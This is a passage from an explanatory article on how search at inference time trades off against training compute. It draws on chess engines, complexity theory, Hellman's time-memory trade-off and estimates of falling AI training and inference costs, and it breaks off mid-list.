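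The quality of the checker mattered more than the search method. With Llama-3.1-8B and a specially trained checker, the new method scored 62.4 percent on another set of benchmarks. When Llama checked its own steps instead, the score fell to 45.1 percent. Best-of-N with this weaker checker scored 40.2 percent, barely above the 39.6 percent for a single answer.

### Two-player games

A perfect guesser can write down the solution to a puzzle, and checking that solution is enough to prove it correct. Even perfect guesses leave a lot to prove in a game such as chess, because a claim about a move has to hold against every reply.

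Chess programs have long used alpha-beta pruning to avoid examining every line of play. Suppose a program already has a move worth 5 points and finds that the opponent can hold another move to 3. It can skip the opponent's other replies to that second move, because they can only lower that move's value. The saving depends on trying good moves first. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that alpha-beta still examines every position with the worst ordering.

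Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, worked out the best case. If every position offers b moves and the program looks d moves ahead, even perfect ordering leaves

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions to examine, where ⌈ ⌉ and ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding up and down. No algorithm can establish the exact value of such a tree with fewer.

*Research Re* (Plaat, 1996) explains the formula using two strategies. To show that the first player can get at least a certain score, the program needs one good move at each of that player's turns and has to consider every reply. To show that the first player can't get more, it needs one good reply at each of the opponent's turns and has to consider all the first player's moves. Each strategy branches at only about half the turns, which halves the exponent. The two strategies share one final position, so the formula subtracts 1.

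For b = 35, a typical figure for chess, and d = 8, each strategy covers 35⁴ = 1,500,625 positions. Together they cover about 3 million, compared with 2.25 trillion in the full tree, a compression factor of 750,000. The number of positions they cover still grows exponentially with depth, whereas a perfect guesser would need only eight steps to write out an eight-step puzzle solution.

Real games differ slightly from this model, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position and the number of available moves varies. Plaat found that these differences made alpha-beta's best case at least 1.25 times as large as the smallest possible proof in chess, and about twice as large in checkers.

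Proving which move is best takes almost as much work as finding the exact value. The program has to show that the best move guarantees some score, which means checking 35⁴ positions, and that none of the other 34 moves can beat it, which means checking another 34 × 35³. The total is 2.96 million positions, 1.4 percent fewer than finding the exact value takes. If the first move leads to a forced win, the program can skip the second part because no other move can do better.

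A program doesn't need such a proof to find a good move. AlphaGo played at a superhuman level without proving that its moves were best. When a program stops after eight moves, even the "exact value" depends on its estimates of how good the final positions are. The minimum applies to proofs about the tree and therefore doesn't limit how well a program can play.

### Where no reliable checker exists

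The million attempts in the 20-step example are useful only if the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and all the right ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If an attempt has a one in a million chance of being right (p), and the checker accepts a wrong answer one time in a thousand (f), only about one accepted answer in a thousand is right. For half of them to be right, f has to be about one in a million too. More attempts don't raise the share that are right, because each new one has the same chance of being wrongly accepted.

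Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit on two programming benchmarks whose tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. When wrong answers carry a penalty, the best number of attempts was often less than 10. They conclude that, when tests are imperfect, repeated attempts can't bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. A formal proof checker examines every step, so it allows far more attempts.

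Without a checker, a system can still generate many answers and choose the most common one. This works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a model generated 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics questions. For many questions it found the right answer, but too rarely for that answer to be the most common.

A learned checker can help, but relying on it more also magnifies its mistakes. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses a method that multiplies the model's probability for an answer by the checker's score raised to a power α. If the checker overrates a wrong answer by 20 percent, that answer gets 1.2 times its proper weight when α is 1 and about 6 times when α is 10.

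Training a checker never to accept a wrong step can also be far harder than training one that is usually right. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a learner that uses examples to find the right checker among a finite set of candidates. If the learner may sometimes accept wrong steps as well as reject right ones, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million candidates mean around 20 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. If it must never accept a wrong step, the same million candidates can lead it to reject right steps 999,999 times in the worst case. Some sets of candidates are much easier, so the difficulty depends on what the designers already know about correct reasoning in that field.

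## How much search can be moved into training?

Better guesses come mostly from training, and the results of past searches make good training material. A network that learns from them can answer questions in one pass that once required a search. In chess, this has produced master-level play without search, although programs that search are still much stronger. Complexity theory also gives reason to doubt that any amount of training could make every hard problem easy.

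AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that teaches itself board games, shows how the transfer works. For each position, its network gives a probability for every move and a prediction of the result. Training repeats four steps:

1. A Monte Carlo tree search runs hundreds of simulations from the current position. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates.
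2. The program counts how many simulations began with each move. Suppose the network gave 60 percent to a move that wins a pawn, but the search found a dangerous reply and spent most of its simulations on a quieter move.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its probabilities come closer to those shares. In similar positions, the network then leans towards the quieter move before any search.
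4. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better shares to learn from.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the same procedure in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

### Weights as an advice string

Complexity theorists model this kind of preparation with an advice string, which is extra information that an algorithm receives along with its input. The advice may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that these are exactly the problems with polynomial-size circuits, because a circuit can have the advice built in. A trained network resembles such a circuit because its developers fix the weights before anyone asks a question, and the same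 weights are used for every question.

The definition allows unlimited time to prepare the advice but limits its length. Without that limit, every problem would be easy, because the advice could list all the answers. For yes-or-no questions of 100 bits, the list would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰ bits. A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹² bits, so its weights have to store something more compact than a list of answers.

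In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed that polynomial advice is unlikely to be enough for NP-complete problems. They proved that if satisfiability is in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, a result now called the Karp–Lipton theorem. The hierarchy sorts problems by how often their statements alternate between "there is" and "for every". Satisfiability is on the first level, because it asks whether there is an assignment that works. A second-level problem asks whether there is an x such that every y passes some quick test, and each higher level adds another alternation. If the hierarchy collapsed to its second level, every problem in it could be stated with two of these phrases.

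The proof rewrites a question with many alternations as "there is an advice string that solves satisfiability, and with its help the answer is yes". Checking the string takes only one "for every". An algorithm with good advice can find a solution by fixing one variable at a time and asking whether a solution remains. This procedure fails to produce a solution when the algorithm wrongly answers "yes", and any solution to the formula refutes a wrong "no".

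Most complexity theorists believe that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, and therefore that no polynomial-length advice makes satisfiability solvable in polynomial time, however long the advice takes to compute. This is a conjecture, and it concerns the hardest inputs as input length grows, so a network could still answer most practical questions in one pass.

*On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* lists similar results for larger complexity classes, including one that contains chess on boards of any size. If polynomial advice were enough to decide who wins these generalized chess games, every true claim about the winner would have a short proof that a computer could check quickly using random numbers. Ordinary chess has only one board size, so no theorem of this kind applies to it.

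In *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, Nebel (2000) studied planning problems, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a start to a goal. He asked when a set of actions could be translated in advance into a simpler language. The translator had unlimited time, but its output had to stay polynomial in size, and it could not see the start or the goal, because then it could solve the problem and write down the answer. Some actions have conditional effects, like a typesetting command that corrects the citations only if a bibliography file exists. Nebel proved that no translation can remove such effects if plans may grow only in proportion to their original length, although a translation exists if they may grow polynomially.

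### Hellman's time–memory trade-off

In code-breaking, an exact formula describes how much preparation can save. Hellman's *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (1980) considers a cipher with N possible keys. An attacker can try all N keys in each attack, or encrypt a fixed message under every key once and store all N results. Hellman found a method that takes less time per attack than the first approach and less memory than the second.

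Let f be the function that encrypts the fixed message under a key and shortens the result to the length of a key. The attacker picks m random keys, applies f to each t times in a row to form a chain, and stores only the first and last key of each chain. To find an unknown key, the attacker starts from the encrypted message and applies f until the result matches a stored endpoint. Recomputing that chain from its start then reveals the key, though occasionally the match is a false alarm.

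One table covers about m × t keys. If m × t² is much larger than N, the chains start to run into one another and the table wastes space. The attacker therefore sets m × t² = N and prepares about t tables, each with a slightly different f. The memory is M = m × t entries and the time per key is T = t² operations, so

T × M² = N²

With m = t, both time and memory equal N^(2/3). The Data Encryption Standard cipher had 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. After preparation, finding a key takes around 1.7 × 10¹¹ operations, a compression factor of about 400,000. Hellman estimated that the cost per key would fall by a factor of only 500, from $5,000 to $10, because memory was expensive.

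The preparation takes N operations. A plain search tries half the keys on average, so the attacker makes up for the preparation after breaking about two keys. But for a modern 128-bit key, N is about 3 × 10³⁸, so nobody could finish the preparation.

*Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) reports that Hellman's formula is still the best known for random functions, apart from logarithmic factors. The best proved lower bound is only T × M ≥ N. With Hellman's memory, that bound doesn't rule out a time of N^(1/3), which for 2⁵⁶ keys would be a further speedup by a factor of 400,000. For quantum computers, *Tight Quantum Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion* (2020) proves that advice of up to about √N bits doesn't speed up Grover's search.

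Hellman's method treats f as random, so it can't exploit any pattern in the problem. The known guarantee is worse for functions with an unfavourable structure. *Data Structures Meet Cryptography* (2019) gives N^(3/4) for both time and memory. Chess positions have a lot of helpful structure that a network can learn.

### New chess programs on old computers

Programmers can also do this preparation by hand, by writing better rules for evaluating positions and skipping bad moves. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how much such work had improved chess programs. Hippke had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs without a neural network, play against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. He measured its strength in Elo points, a scale on which a player with a 200-point lead scores about 76 percent of the available points.

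Stockfish 8 reached world champion Garry Kasparov's rating of 2850 at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

These figures depend on matching program speeds to old processors. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke repeated the work using measured positions per second instead of general processor speeds. In this analysis, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, while ordinary desktop programs reached it in about 2006. Hippke warned that the match between speeds and years could be wrong by a factor of a few, and that the program had to be recompiled for the oldest processors.

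The gain also depends on the level of play. Cutting Stockfish 8's search 32-fold, from 17.5 million positions per move to 546,000, lowered its rating by only 205 points. A 32-fold cut from 136,500 positions to 4,300 lowered it by 1,074.

Readers asked whether programmers had tuned Stockfish for certain search sizes. Hippke replied that they test mostly with very fast games on modern machines, which still search millions of positions per move, so nobody optimises for 1990s speeds. An older program, Houdini 3, lost strength along a different curve. Comparing Stockfish with itself may also exaggerate how much it weakens when slowed down. From version 3 to version 13, Stockfish gained 631 points in its own tests but 379 on a rating list with many different programs. If the same bias affected the slowed-down copies, the true gain from better algorithms was larger than Hippke estimated.

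In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke measured how much more compute older chess engines need to match newer ones. Rebel 6, from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish 14, so the gap between them was too large to measure. In games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute (1.5 orders of magnitude) to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Hippke attributed 50 to 70 percent of the rating gain over that period to better algorithms and the rest to faster hardware.

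Stored answers contributed much less. Tables of perfect play for all positions with up to seven pieces take up 140 terabytes and add about 50 points.

Neural chess programs lose more strength on slow machines than conventional programs do. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero played at a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed half as much compute to reach the same rating. A network has to finish a full pass before it can evaluate a position, and some networks are too large for an old computer's memory.

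### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues measured how well a network can play chess without search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict those scores. The network rates each legal move once and plays the one it rates highest. Few of the test puzzles had appeared in training, so the network wasn't just remembering positions.

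The largest network earned a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Humans often resign lost positions, while programs play on and benefit from the network's trouble finishing won games. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes. The player did use some search, because it relied on Stockfish to choose a move when all its best moves looked certain to win.

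*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient network designed for the chessboard. It represents each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts its attention to how pieces move in the current position. The network plays at a rating of 2374 with a single pass of 7.6 billion operations per move. The 270-million-parameter network plays at 2299 and uses 427 billion operations per move, about 56 times as many.

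The table compares these networks with programs that search. The ratings come from two tournaments that both fixed the 270-million-parameter network's rating at 2299, so small differences between ratings mean little.

| Program | Positions evaluated per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, no search | 1 | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, with search | 400 | 2470 |
| Older Leela network, no search | 1 | 2292 |
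| Older Leela network, with search | 400 | 2858 |
| Chessformer, no search | 1 | 2374 |
| Chessformer, each legal move rated once | about 20 | 2466 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per move | not stated | 2935 |

A single pass of Chessformer comes within about 100 Elo points of AlphaZero with a 400-position search, and rating each legal move once closes the gap. But Chessformer is still 484 points behind the older Leela network with search, a gap at which the weaker player scores about 6 percent. Search remains useful because a better network improves it too. Adding Chessformer to the full Leela program raised its strength by more than 100 points, and Leela later beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

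*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured how much search improved one small chess network with 6.3 million parameters. The network's rating was 1658 without search, 2456 with 100 simulations per move, 2925 with 1,000 and 3251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations added about 800 points, while the last tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000, added 137.

Imitating search may not be the best way to train a network to play without it. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, therefore trained the Chessformer network further on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained only about 17 ± 8 points, and they caution that choosing the best of many versions inflates even that figure. They also avoid the word "grandmaster" because nobody has tested these networks in long games.

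In a single pass, the original network solved 99.9 percent of puzzles with a forced checkmate in one move, but 77 percent with a mate in four and 58 percent with a mate in five. We would expect this decline if the number of positions needed to prove a win multiplies with depth, as in alpha-beta search, while the network's number of layers stays fixed. However, in 71 percent of its failures, the right move was the network's second choice, so a very small search might correct many of them. Training on puzzles alone raised accuracy on a general puzzle set from 93.9 to 96.8 percent but lowered playing strength by 258 points, so puzzle scores can overstate how much search a network has absorbed.

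### The exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search training can replace in Hex, a board game in which each of two players tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then had some of the 9 × 9 networks play with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training compute, a network could reach the same strength using about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, until the search was down to one position. At this rate, reducing a search from 512 positions to one takes about 200 times as much training compute.

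Jones had expected compute to improve play much more when used for search than for training, because a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve every decision the network might face. The training compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that continued, a 19 × 19 board would need about 300 million times as much as a 9 × 9 board.

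*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows similarly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. This supports the general pattern, but not the rate of 15.

Language models show the same kind of exchange between training and reasoning compute. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) compared versions of the open model OLMo-2-32B saved at different points in training. Later versions needed fewer words to solve the same number of adversarial mathematics problems. Ruiloba Portilla found that tenfold training compute cut the number of tokens 14-fold. That is very close to Jones's figure, but the number of operations fell only about 4.5-fold if the models with more training compute had √10 times as many parameters, a common rule of thumb, because each token then took more operations.

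### When training repays its cost

Extra training saves compute overall once people have used the model enough. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the break-even point for output tokens, and the same reasoning works for problems:

break-even number of problems = extra training compute / compute saved per problem

Suppose a model took 10²⁴ operations to train and uses 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per problem, and that Jones's exchange rate applies to it. The table shows what happens if its developers increase training compute tenfold three times in a row.

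| Training compute | Operations per problem afterwards | Problems needed to repay this step |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 24 million |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3.6 billion |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 540 billion |

Each step takes ten times as much training compute as the one before and saves a fifteenth as much compute per problem, so it must be used on 150 times as many problems before it saves as much compute as it took. The third step would need about 65 hard problems for every person alive to reach that point. A fourth would bring the compute per problem below 4 × 10¹³ operations, which is what a model with 100 billion active parameters needs to write a 200-token answer. At the less favourable 4.5-fold rate, each step still needs 45 times as many problems as the last.

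A lot of extra training can be worthwhile if a model is widely used. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calculates that a model's use takes more compute than its initial training once it has written more tokens than it was trained on, and reports that this apparently happens with most leading commercial systems. That calculation assumes that training and use take the same compute per token. If training takes six operations per parameter for each token and use takes two, the model has to write three times as many tokens as it was trained on before the compute for use catches up.

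Some developers already train small models on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,875 and Qwen2-0.5B on 24,000, based on the training figures in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026). The same paper points out that the supply of useful text limits how far this can go. Its method instead does extra computation on the same data in separate offline phases, without slowing the model's responses.

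Preparation can take a lot of computation in chess too. Stockfish used 8,864 days of processor time to label Ruoss and colleagues' data at 50 milliseconds per score. In that time, it could have chosen over 500 million moves by the same method. Braun's training used about 100 billion simulations, enough to choose a million moves at 100,000 simulations each.

### What chess does not show

Chess is an unusually favourable case for moving search into training because its rules and board size don't change. Programmers and mathematicians, by contrast, keep meeting new software and new definitions, and their problems have no maximum size. Even in chess, Miłosz and colleagues note that a network playing without search reaches different positions from those in the search-guided games it learned from.

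Second, a chess program can generate as many examples as its developers' computing budget allows. Braun's system played 3.25 million games in two and a half days. A language model can also generate its own practice problems, but someone has to make sure they are varied and resemble the problems people need to solve.

Third, every finished game has a definite result, so even a weak player gets a useful signal. A formal proof checker is just as exact, but a search that never finds a proof leaves no successful example to imitate. For a business plan or a scientific hypothesis, the result may take years and still be ambiguous.

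## How fast is the compute behind a given level of AI performance falling?

The compute needed to answer questions at a given level of performance has probably been falling about threefold a year. The compute needed to train a model to a given level has been falling faster, perhaps tenfold a year. Both figures are very uncertain, and reducing one kind of compute can require using more of the other.

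### The price of an answer

Most leading developers don't publish how many operations their models perform, so researchers use prices to estimate progress in inference efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) took prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, leaving out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

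| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Open models only, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | too little data |

The last column corrects for shrinking profit margins and cheaper hardware. It includes only open models, whose parameters are public. Anyone can run these models, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them, which removes most of the effect of shrinking margins. Gundlach and colleagues then divided the yearly price fall by 1.43 to allow for cheaper hardware. The remaining fall, about threefold a year, is the nearest thing to a measured compression factor for reasoning compute. It still includes some savings that don't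 reduce the number of operations, such as those from software that keeps chips busier.

The result depends on which models are in the sample. The adjusted price on GPQA Diamond did not fall when the sample included all open models, even those that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for other things, such as speed. On SWE-bench Verified, the interval includes zero progress.

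Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This can happen even while prices fall. If the price of a given amount of reasoning falls tenfold but a new record takes a hundred times as much reasoning, the record costs ten times as much as the last one. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond fixed, scores rose only about half as fast.

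### Tokens per answer

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent figures, and its authors have since updated it with models from 2026. The benchmark has 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. Du and colleagues chose the problems on which models differed most in how many tokens they used, so the gaps are larger than on an ordinary test. The last column of the table divides the cost of each model's output by the number of problems it solved.

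| Model and effort setting | Problems solved | Average tokens | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 180 | 13,271 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 172 | 4,692 | $0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 169 | 28,582 | $0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 166 | 7,481 | $0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum | 165 | 83,585 | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 164 | 3,177 | $0.06 |

Claude Opus 4.7 solved almost as many problems as Opus 4.6 while cutting token use by a factor of 3.8. But the two versions solved somewhat different problems, with accuracy rising from 70 to 85 percent in science and falling from 88 to 81 percent in mathematics. The 3.8 is therefore only a rough compression factor, even if both versions use the same number of operations per token.

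DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 to reach about the same accuracy, but its tokens were about 50 times cheaper, so each solved problem cost half as much. GPT-5.4's parameter count isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which model performed fewer operations.

The hardest problems account for much of the spending. GPT-5.5 solved eight more problems at extra high effort than at medium effort, but the run cost $51 more. That is over $6 for each extra problem, about 40 times the average cost per problem at medium effort.

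Larger models sometimes use less total compute. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, wrote 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5 percent of them. The largest model in the same family, with 17 billion active parameters, wrote 26,200 tokens per problem and solved 67.5 percent. By the two-operation rule, the smaller model performed more than twice as many operations per problem, and over seven times as many per solved problem.

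Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, did not find this advantage. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on four simple tasks: adding numbers, checking nested brackets, finding the parity of a string of bits and looking up an item in a list. Larger models could handle longer inputs. In the addition task, the chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially as the list grew, dropping by the same proportion with about every 26 extra numbers for the smallest model and every 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied this interval by about 1.6.

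But when the models answered correctly, the larger ones did not consistently write shorter answers. A 70-billion-parameter model performs about 47 times as many operations per token as one with 1.5 billion.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Du and colleagues averaged over right and wrong answers, and a small model that can't solve a problem can write a great deal before it stops. Laber and colleagues counted only correct answers. All their models had also learned to reason by imitating the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which may have made their reasoning similar. For addition and parity, the need to work through the input step by step may also limit how short a chain can be. The look-up task needs only a single retrieval, so that limit doesn't explain why the models wrote 43 to 48 percent more tokens each time the list doubled in length.

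Training can remove some of this excess. Du and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a penalty for long answers, which was smaller on harder problems. The average answer length fell from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, and accuracy on their mathematics problems rose from 14.5 to 15.5 percent.

Token use also has little to do with a problem's theoretical difficulty. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, without tools, on 12 standard algorithmic problems with lists of 10 to 100 items. The rank correlation between a problem's worst-case running time and the average number of tokens was between 0.01 and 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One model needed more tokens to sort 80 numbers with 50 percent accuracy than to solve some problems with much worse running times, including subset sum, the NP-hard form of the knapsack problem described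 earlier. Sorting requires the model to write out the whole list without a mistake, whereas it can often find a subset with the right total by trying a few likely combinations.

Wu and colleagues propose a measure based on how accuracy grows with the token budget. They have a model write one long chain of thought, cut it off at budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, and ask for an answer each time. They plot accuracy against the logarithm of the budget. The score is the share of the graph above the curve. If accuracy rises in a straight line on this graph from 0 at 1,000 tokens to 50 percent at 4,000 and 100 percent at 16,000, the score is 0.5. If it rises in a straight line to 100 percent at 4,000 tokens and stays there, the score is 0.25.

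Mostly the same problems scored high across different models. But on a set of 200 mathematics problems, the scores had almost no correlation with labels meant to approximate how hard people find each problem. A problem that looks hard to a mathematician may therefore not take models much compute.

### Estimates for training

For training, researchers compare how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same performance. In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated that the compute needed had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. That estimate covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later estimates include some of the gains from post-training, such as training on worked problems.

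One difficulty is that benchmarks don't last. Models soon score close to 100 percent on an old test, while older models score close to zero on a new one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50 percent when the two are equal. Since many models took several of the tests, the overlaps fix everyone's position. The next step relates capability to training compute:

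capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Their average estimate of k was 0.168. Among models that set new records, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

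This result depends heavily on 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20, because extra compute appeared to help the 3.1 models less. When compute accounts for less of the observed progress, the formula attributes more of it to better software.

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper uses a more direct method. For each level of performance, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute, which is about 60-fold as a weighted average over the levels and 16-fold at the median.

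One objection was that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 inflated the estimate, because their developers had used so much compute that later models could easily match them with less. When Aaron Scher, who made the estimate, recalculated it without those two models, the headline average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

The spread between levels is a more serious problem, with estimates ranging from about 2-fold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. With so few models at each level, a single pair can produce an absurd rate. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 244-million-fold in a year.

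Ho reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. The table compares them with his own best guess, which covers all training compute, including post-training.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Common capability scale, with the effect of compute taken from Llama | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across Llama generations) |
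| MIRI, 2025 | Lines through the models that used least compute | 16-fold or 60-fold; Scher's overall guess is 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, for the overall guess) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgement from the available evidence | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but he thinks it unlikely that different methods would all show rapid progress by coincidence. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU, which also suggests rapid progress, with training compute efficiency rising twofold to fivefold a year.

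The true rate may be lower. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also had the best software, the study could have confused the effects of compute and software. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Developers also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which can make progress look faster than it is on ordinary work.

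### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the training compute needed to match a level of performance after some model has first reached it. Frontier progress is how much improvements in algorithms and data help developers reach levels that no model has reached before. Researchers can calculate catch-up progress from a list of models with their scores and training compute. To estimate frontier progress, they have to guess how well the old methods would have performed if someone had scaled them up, which usually nobody did.

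Catch-up is probably faster, mainly because later developers can learn from the first model. In distillation, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. This 33-fold reduction excludes the compute that trained BERT, and nobody could have used this method to reach that performance before BERT existed. Later developers also know that the goal is achievable, and often roughly how to achieve it.

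Two Alibaba models show how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance can fall, and why training and reasoning compute should be measured separately. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better with about 7.8 × 10²³, an elevenfold reduction. But the newer model reasons at length, and it wrote about 60 million tokens on a standard set of benchmarks, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Its reasoning compute was still lower because it has 3 billion active parameters instead of 72 billion, but the reduction was only about 3.4-fold.

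The catch-up rate is the relevant one for predicting when a capability will become widely available, and it also determines how long a rule based on training compute remains meaningful. Forecasting how fast the best systems will improve requires the frontier rate. Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure is closer to the frontier rate, because they used record-setting models and tried to exclude distilled ones.

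### What the gains consist of

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is surprising because the two models have broadly similar designs. The two main explanations researchers have offered are that a few old inventions became more valuable as developers scaled up and that the training data improved.

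Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the first explanation by training small models with old and new methods. Most individual changes since 2017, such as better ways to encode word order, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, predicted a total reduction by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

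The transformer itself differed in that its advantage over the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, grew with training compute. An LSTM reads text one token at a time. The researchers measured each network's loss, which is lower when the network predicts the next token better, and subtracted the part that no model could remove. As training compute C grew, the remaining loss shrank in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the transformer. These exponents imply that the transformer's compute advantage grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

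An earlier version of the study put the advantage at 6.3-fold for 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold for 3 × 10¹⁶. As Epoch AI notes, a simple extrapolation of that trend to 10²³ gives more than 20,000-fold. The revised version has 7.9-fold and 29-fold in the measured range. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, it gives a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the changes studied:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
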